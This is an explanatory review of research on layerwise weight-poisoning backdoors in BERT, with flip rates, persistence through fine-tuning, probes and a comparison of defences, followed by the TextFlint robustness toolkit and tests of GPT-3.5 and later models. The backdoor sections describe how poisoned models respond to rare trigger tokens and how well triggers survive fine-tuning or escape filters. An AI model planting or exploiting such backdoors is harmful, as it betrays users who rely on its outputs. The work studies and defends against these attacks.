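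The comparison with RIPPLe leaves out embedding surgery, the step that had helped most at higher learning rates. Li and colleagues write that the step changes the vectors of popular words, which would make the comparison unfair. But as Kurita and colleagues describe it, the step replaces only the rare trigger's vector, using an average of the popular words' vectors. In their tests at a learning rate of 0.00005, with IMDB as the poisoning data and SST-2 as the victim's data, it raised RIPPLe's flip rate from 29.6 to 52.8 per cent. The 18.0 per cent in the table is therefore not the best the earlier attack could do.

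### Where the backdoor sits

Li and colleagues ran two probes on models they had poisoned and fine-tuned with SST-2. In the first, they classified texts using the classification token's vector from each layer. In the layerwise model, vectors from even the first layers produced the right label for clean reviews and the attacker's label for triggered ones. The flip rate dropped only in the top few layers, which is consistent with fine-tuning having mainly changed those layers.

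For the second probe, they replaced the trigger in a text with another rare token, "nm", and measured the distance between the two versions' vectors at four layers. In a clean model, the classification token's vectors stayed close together. They were also close in the RIPPLe model's lower layers, which suggests that its backdoor lies near the top. Only the layerwise model's vectors differed from the first layers onward.

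Li and colleagues conclude that normal fine-tuning works by shifting the top layers, but the probes measure what the layers produce, not how far their weights moved. Better evidence comes from *MBTSAD* (Ding, Niu and Yi, 2025), which tested several backdoors against a defence that resets the last layer's weights and then fine-tunes the model on clean data. On IMDB the defence cut the flip rate of a BadNet model from 89.9 to 37.3 per cent, but that of a layerwise model only from 95.5 to 92.2. On SST-2 it cut the layerwise model's rate from 94.4 to 47.2 per cent, so the top layer does matter there.

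In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) independently tested persistence by poisoning models with SST-2 and fine-tuning them on the larger IMDB dataset. The flip rate of RIPPLe with embedding surgery fell from 100 to 16.8 per cent, and that of the layerwise attack fell from 90.1 to 61.0 per cent. The layerwise result is much higher than the Fudan paper's own figure for the same pair of datasets, and it is unclear why. The layerwise test was also harder, because it used a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.0001, against 0.00002 for RIPPLe. The higher rate may explain why the layerwise model's accuracy on normal IMDB reviews was only 85.6 per cent, against 93.0 for RIPPLe. Two attacks that rewrite more of the text persisted better, with flip rates of 77.1 and 92.7 per cent after fine-tuning, but they changed its meaning much more.

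### Which defences stop it

Li and colleagues state in the abstract that previous defences cannot resist the attack, but they tested only two: a higher learning rate and the scan for single words. They did not test ONION, a filter that its developers released in November 2020 and later presented at the same conference as the Fudan paper.

The ONION filter uses the language model GPT-2 to measure a text's perplexity. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) explains that ONION deletes each token in turn and measures the perplexity again. If deleting "cf" lowers the perplexity sharply, "cf" is probably a trigger, and ONION removes it before the classifier processes the text. The defender doesn't need to know in advance which tokens the attacker chose.

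In *Fine-mixing*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested ONION and other defences against the single-token version of the layerwise attack. ONION cut the flip rate on SST-2 from 100 to 11.0 per cent, which is close to what a clean model might score. Accuracy on normal reviews fell from 91.9 to 89.3 per cent. The loss can be larger, because the filter sometimes removes useful words. In a test by Cui and colleagues, ONION lowered a clean model's accuracy from 91.1 to 86.8 per cent.

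The two-token trigger may be even easier to filter. Cui and colleagues found that the layerwise trigger raised perplexity by an average of 703, twice as much as the trigger for RIPPLe with embedding surgery. *BadPre* (2021), which describes a different backdoor, reports that ONION often removes only one of two trigger words, and that the remaining word can still activate that backdoor. The Fudan attack trains the model to ignore either token alone, so removing one should be enough. This is an inference, because Cui and colleagues did not include the layerwise attack in their defence tests, and Zhang and colleagues used only the single-token version.

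Other defences repair the model instead of the text. Zhang and colleagues' Fine-mixing needs a trusted copy of the original BERT. It replaces a random share of the suspect model's weights with the original ones, then fine-tunes the mixture on a few clean examples. Because it replaces weights in every layer, placing a backdoor in the lower layers does little to protect it.

Fine-mixing also checks word vectors. For each word, it measures how far the vector has moved from the original BERT's and divides this distance by the logarithm of the word's frequency. The vectors of rare words should barely move in normal training, so a large shift in one is suspicious. In one model with an ordinary single-word backdoor, the trigger scored 0.44 and every other word scored less than 0.1. The defence restores the original vectors of the 200 highest-scoring words. Because it examines words one at a time,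 it would not need to search 466 million pairs to find a two-token trigger, but it is untested whether both tokens would stand out as clearly.

The next table shows label flip rates (%) on SST-2 from the two studies that tested several defences against the layerwise attack. STRIP and RAP detect triggered texts by altering them and checking whether the prediction is unusually stable. Fine-pruning removes parts of the network before fine-tuning. Fine-purifying looks for poisoned weights by analysing how the weights changed.

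| Defence | Zhang and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 94.4 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 100 | 93.4 |
| ONION | 11.0 | not tested |
| STRIP | 28.6 | 93.7 |
| RAP | 18.7 | 53.3 |
| Fine-pruning | 100 | 18.5 |
| Fine-mixing | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| Fine-purifying | not tested | 15.1 |
| MBTSAD | not tested | 15.9 |

Both studies support the main claim that a layerwise backdoor survives ordinary fine-tuning. The result by Zhang and colleagues is weak evidence because they fine-tuned on only 64 clean examples, and simpler backdoors also survived. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned on clean data, using 20 per cent of the training data. This lowered BadNet's flip rate from 89.9 to 65.0 per cent but hardly affected the layerwise attack.

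The difference in data may also explain the conflicting results for fine-pruning. A defender with 64 examples can't remove much of the network without losing too much accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues required at least 89 per cent. Ding and colleagues had more data to restore accuracy after pruning, and accepted 88.4 per cent. The conflicting results for STRIP are harder to explain.

Fine-mixing worked in both studies, but a defender can't use it without the matching original weights, which may be unavailable if, for example, someone has changed the model's architecture. MBTSAD, the method of Ding and colleagues, does not need them. It retrains the suspect model on clean texts with some words split at random, so that "funny" becomes "fu nny", and then uses the retrained model as a teacher to correct the suspect model. On SST-2 this left accuracy on normal text unchanged at 90.7 per cent.

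Kurita and colleagues had suggested the easier precaution of comparing a downloaded file's checksum (a short code calculated from its contents) with the one the original publisher lists. This exposes a tampered copy of BERT on a mirror site, but it does not help if the publisher is the attacker.

### Persistence in later research

Work from 2026 also suggests that whether a backdoor survives further training depends heavily on the setup. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) studied image classifiers with BadNet backdoors. Using the same settings, fine-tuning on clean data removed the backdoor in all 11 runs in one setup but in only 1 of 8 in another. The setups differed in the network and in how much of the training data carried the trigger, among other things.

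An attacker who can alter a model's architecture can build a more durable backdoor into it. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, cite research showing that such a backdoor can survive any later change to the weights, including fine-tuning. Layerwise poisoning leaves the architecture alone, so further training can still alter its backdoor. Neither paper measures how long poisoned weights last in a large language model, but *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* argues that size makes such models harder to verify. GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,600 times as many as BERT-base.

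## TextFlint: testing models on systematically altered text

TextFlint is a toolkit that alters many texts by known rules so that a developer can count the errors a model then makes. Gui and colleagues released it in 2021, with rules for English and Chinese. Developers can use it to test how a model handles misspellings, unfamiliar names or a review that praises the food and criticises the service. They can learn little about these cases from BERT-Attack's success rate, because BERT-Attack searches for whatever changes will fool one particular model.

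### How a test runs

The user gives TextFlint a dataset, a model and a configuration file that lists the alterations to make. For example, the model might classify reviews and the file might list "Ocr", which imitates the mistakes of software that reads scanned pages. TextFlint puts each review into a standard format and applies the alteration, which might turn "like" into "l1ke" and "cat" into "ca+". The model classifies the original and altered reviews, and TextFlint reports the model's accuracy on each set. If the file lists several alterations, the report groups the results by vocabulary, grammar and meaning to show where the model is weak.

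Ocr is a transformation, a fixed rule that TextFlint applies without querying the model under test. Different models can therefore be tested on the same altered texts, which makes their scores comparable. TextFlint can also run 16 attack recipes based on an existing library called TextAttack. Like BERT-Attack, these recipes query the model. TextFlint's subpopulation option selects part of a dataset, such as the longest fifth of the items, without altering the text. On MNLI, eight models averaged 88.1 per cent on the shortest fifth and 85.3 per cent on the longest.

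TextFlint has 20 universal transformations, which suit most tasks, and 60 for particular tasks. Gui and colleagues used them to turn 24 datasets, covering 12 tasks, into 6,903 altered ones. They ran more than 67,000 evaluations on 95 models and other systems. One universal transformation, MLMSuggestion, uses a masked language model to propose replacements, as BERT-Attack does, but it does not search for replacements that cause errors.

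### Which answer is right after the change

Many transformations should not change the correct answer. If "Ireland" is misspelled as "Irland", it still refers to a country, and a model that no longer recognises it as one has made a mistake. Other transformations do change the correct answer, so a model that gives the same answer as before is wrong.

The clearest examples come from aspect-based sentiment analysis, in which a model judges the opinion expressed about one named thing. In "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries", the opinion about the burgers is positive. The transformation RevTgt ("reverse target") changes this to "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries", so the answer for burgers should become negative. RevNon ("reverse non-target") changes the original to "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries", and the answer for burgers should stay positive. Each altered text contains one favourable and one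 unfavourable remark, so a model that only counts them will give the same answer for both texts and get one wrong. Both transformations come from an earlier Fudan-led project, described in *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries* (Xing, Jin and colleagues, 2020).

Whether an altered text is a fair test also depends on the task. TextFlint can turn "There is an apple on the desk" into "There is an imponderable on the desk". This makes little sense, but it is a fair test for a model that labels parts of speech, because "imponderable" is clearly a noun there. A test is fair if TextFlint gives the altered text the right label, even if that differs from the original label, whereas BERT-Attack's altered texts were valid only if they kept their original label.

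### What the models got wrong

The table shows some of the main results. Named entity recognition is the task of finding the names in a text and labelling them as people, places, organisations and so on. The F1 score for this task, out of 100, combines the share of names that a model finds with the share of the names it reports that are correct. The inference results are for MNLI's mismatched set.

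| Task and measure | Transformation | BERT-base | Average of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect sentiment, accuracy (%) | RevTgt: reverse the opinion about the target | 90.44 → 37.17 | 86.83 → 31.16 |
| | RevNon: reverse opinions about other things | 90.55 → 52.46 | 87.78 → 67.73 |
| Entity recognition, F1 | CrossCategory: swap in a name from another category | 91.42 → 44.42 | 91.06 → 44.28 |
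| | EntTypos: misspell the names | 92.20 → 85.02 | 91.81 → 82.69 |
| | ConcatSent: join sentences together | 91.43 → 89.91 | 91.07 → 89.45 |
| Inference, accuracy (%) | NumWord: change a number | 82.97 → 49.16 | 86.00 → 50.60 |
| | SwapSyn: swap in synonyms | 84.45 → 77.49 | 87.15 → 80.66 |

Changes aimed at the core of a task lowered scores much more than simple changes did. Joining sentences barely affected entity recognition, while CrossCategory cut the average score by more than half. Replacing words with synonyms lowered BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI by seven points, far less than BERT-Attack's targeted replacements did.

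BERT-base's fall to 37.17 per cent under RevTgt may be partly due to how the model was tested. Gui and colleagues also tested a version called BERT+aspect, and the name suggests that only this version receives the aspect along with the text. If so, BERT-base has to classify the sentiment of "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" without any indication of which food is meant, which no model could do reliably. BERT+aspect still fell sharply, from 90.32 to 62.59 per cent.

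CrossCategory raises a similar doubt. In the published example, "I love NLP" becomes "I love Shanghai". Shanghai is a place, so if the answer key kept the old name's category, a correct answer would be marked wrong. All ten models, from BERT to older designs, scored between 41 and 47 after the change, so the answer key might have limited the scores more than the models' ability did.

TextFlint can also alter training data. Gui and colleagues retrained the ten aspect-sentiment models on such data and report a significant improvement, with average accuracy on RevTgt rising from 29.99 to 44.97 per cent. Some of this improvement is an illusion. BERT-base's accuracy on RevTgt fell from 38.02 to 16.76 per cent, and its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for "positive", "negative" and "neutral", was 9.57. If a model gives every text the same label, and that label is right for a share a of them,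 its F1 is 2a/(1 + a) for that label and zero for the other two. This gives

macro-F1 = 2a ÷ (3 × (1 + a))

With a at 0.1676, the formula gives 0.0957, which matches the published score. BERT-base's scores on RevNon fit the formula too, so retraining had almost certainly left it predicting the same label for every example. The largest gain on RevTgt, from 14.99 to 76.26 per cent for a model called MGAN, also fits. MGAN seems to have ended up predicting the label that RevTgt makes most common, and its accuracy on RevNon fell from 69.42 to 14.09 per cent.

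### What the human ratings measured

To check whether people found the altered texts acceptable, Gui and colleagues sampled 100 pairs of original and altered texts for each transformation in each task, about 50,000 texts in all. Three native speakers, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, rated the texts from 1 to 5 for plausibility (whether the text was natural and logical) and grammaticality (whether it was free of syntax errors). Most ratings fell only a little. ConcatSent lowered plausibility from 4.14 to 3.54 because the joined sentences were often unrelated, but it hardly affected grammaticality.

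Neither rating measures whether the assigned label was right. "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries" is equally plausible whether the burgers are labeled positive or negative. Replacing words with antonyms can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but it lowered the ratings only slightly. TextFlint's automatic checks, such as perplexity and the share of words changed, do not measure whether labels are correct either.

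The evidence for the burger transformations is better, because Xing and colleagues had people check the sentiment. Over 92 per cent of the texts in their test set were fluent and expressed the intended opinion about every aspect. Errors in the other 8 per cent could not account for BERT+aspect's drop of nearly 28 points. Researchers still use this test set. *GHI* (2026), for example, includes a score of 74.97 per cent for DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the set's restaurant reviews.

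The results support the claim that a model can score 90 per cent on an ordinary test set without having properly learned the task. They do not support Gui and colleagues' broader conclusion that most of the models they tested are "almost unusable in real scenarios", because the researchers designed many of the transformations to expose weaknesses and did not measure how often such texts occur in practice. Everyday errors did less damage. Misspelled names lowered the average entity-recognition score by about nine points, and the average for three commercial services, from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, by about seven. But mixed opinions are common in real reviews, and a restaurant could not learn much about its burgers from a model that is wrong nearly four times in ten when the opinion about them changes.

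### GPT-3.5

Two years later the group used the toolkit to test a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) tested it using 66 of the toolkit's transformations, 21 datasets and about 116,000 test samples. They described each task in a prompt, sometimes with one or more solved examples, instead of fine-tuning the model. They averaged the results of three differently worded prompts.

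One transformation adds a misleading sentence to the passages in SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. This lowered GPT-3.5's scores much less than BERT's. BERT's F1 score fell from 87.09 to 32.47, while GPT-3.5's fell from 88.20 to 70.75 with one example in the prompt and from 66.84 to 55.59 without one. GPT-3.5's scores also varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of almost ten points, so the wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the misleading sentence.

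The largest average drops that Chen and colleagues highlight are 35.74 percentage points in inference and 43.59 in sentiment analysis. The inference figure comes from MNLI, where adding an irrelevant sentence cut accuracy from 73.66 to 37.92 per cent with three examples in the prompt. The sentiment figure appears to come from the restaurant reviews, where reversing the opinions about other things (RevNon) cut accuracy from 91.58 to 47.93 per cent with no examples in the prompt. With three examples, accuracy fell only to 70.95 per cent, so part of the weakness lay in how the prompt explained the task.

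A transformation can also make a model look more robust than it is. In the MRPC dataset, a model classifies whether two sentences mean the same thing. When NumWord changed the numbers, the score of a fine-tuned BERT fell from 91.14 per cent to zero, while that of GPT-3.5 rose from 74.63 to 94.44. Chen and colleagues note that some transformations turn pairs that all match into pairs that all differ. A model that tends to answer "different" will then score well, whether or not it has detected the change.

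On IMDB, the transformations hardly affected GPT-3.5. Its main problem there was that it sometimes answered "neutral", although the prompt allowed only "positive" or "negative". It did this more often when the prompt included more examples, and its accuracy on the original reviews fell from about 92 per cent with one example to 86 per cent with three. Chen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model on sentiment data with three labels.

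### Newer models

Later models are better at simple classification. *FLUKE* (2025) applies the same alterations to old and new models. In sentiment analysis, misspellings produced a failure rate of 4 per cent for BERT and zero for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. Changes to the sentiment itself caused more failures, with rates of 19 per cent for BERT, 11 for GPT-5 and 10 for R1. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025) also tests changes that should reverse the answer, and GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.96 on the original texts and 0.98 on the reversed ones. That test may have been unusually easy for GPT-4-Turbo, because another version of GPT-4 wrote the reversed texts.

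*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that typos at a rate of 10 per cent barely affected the Qwen models on an inference test, but that typos did more harm in reasoning tasks. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one letter with a neighbour on the keyboard in 10 per cent of the words in each prompt. This lowered the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 across four benchmarks from 90.8 to 81.5 per cent. With the model's reasoning mode on, accuracy fell further, from 90.5 to 75.8 per cent.

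Zhu and colleagues trace the problem to sub-word tokens. A misspelled word splits into unusual pieces, which draw the model's attention (the weight it gives each token when processing the others) away from the rest of the text. To test this, they restored the original tokens, the original attention pattern or both while four smaller models processed misspelled maths problems. Restoring both recovered 45 to 71 per cent of the lost accuracy in three of the models. Restoring attention alone generally made the results worse, since the model then gave weight to the right positions but those positions still held the wrong tokens. This may explain why spell-checking and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help.

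In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each kind of change, they took the version that lowered scores most on each benchmark and averaged the drops. Word-level changes, such as typos and extra spaces, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrases by another language model lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its full settings. For Opus 4.5, reasoning step by step reduced the average drop from the most damaging word-level changes only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

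They also calculate a brittleness score, the share of the variance in a model's results that comes from changes in wording. For example, if a model is given two questions in four versions each, and gets the first right every time and the second right in two versions, the total variance is 0.1875. Differences between versions of the same question contribute 0.125 to that total, so the brittleness is two thirds. The score was about half for most of the models with downloadable weights and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

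Romanou and colleagues list TextFlint among the earlier tools. They also check whether altered questions still have the same right answer, which TextFlint's human ratings did not cover. A language model judged the questions, and three human experts also judged those with the riskiest changes. In 99.8 per cent of the judged cases, the question kept all the crucial information.

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM toolkit of 68 alterations and applies a stricter standard, in which a language model judges whether each altered text means the same as the original. Formatting changes passed every time, but word-level changes passed only 74 per cent of the time. This is lower than the earlier figure, but the two results are compatible because a question can change slightly in meaning and keep its answer. Tran also found that swapping easily confused words changed around fifty answers per model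 but hardly changed any model's overall accuracy, because new mistakes and lucky corrections cancelled out.

### The group's later work on safety

Rui Zheng, Gui and Qi Zhang, who had worked on both TextFlint and the GPT-3.5 study, went on to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to make language models more helpful and less harmful. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), with Zheng as first author, covers PPO, an algorithm for the last step, and *Part II* (2024) covers the reward model. In 2024 the group also released EasyJailbreak, a framework for testing how well language models' safety training withstands attempts to bypass it.

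The GPT-3.5 study follows directly from TextFlint, since it uses the same toolkit and shares several authors. The documented link between TextFlint and the RLHF studies is that some of the same people worked on both. Both concern how far a model's good behaviour extends beyond its training examples, but this does not show that the group reused its earlier methods.
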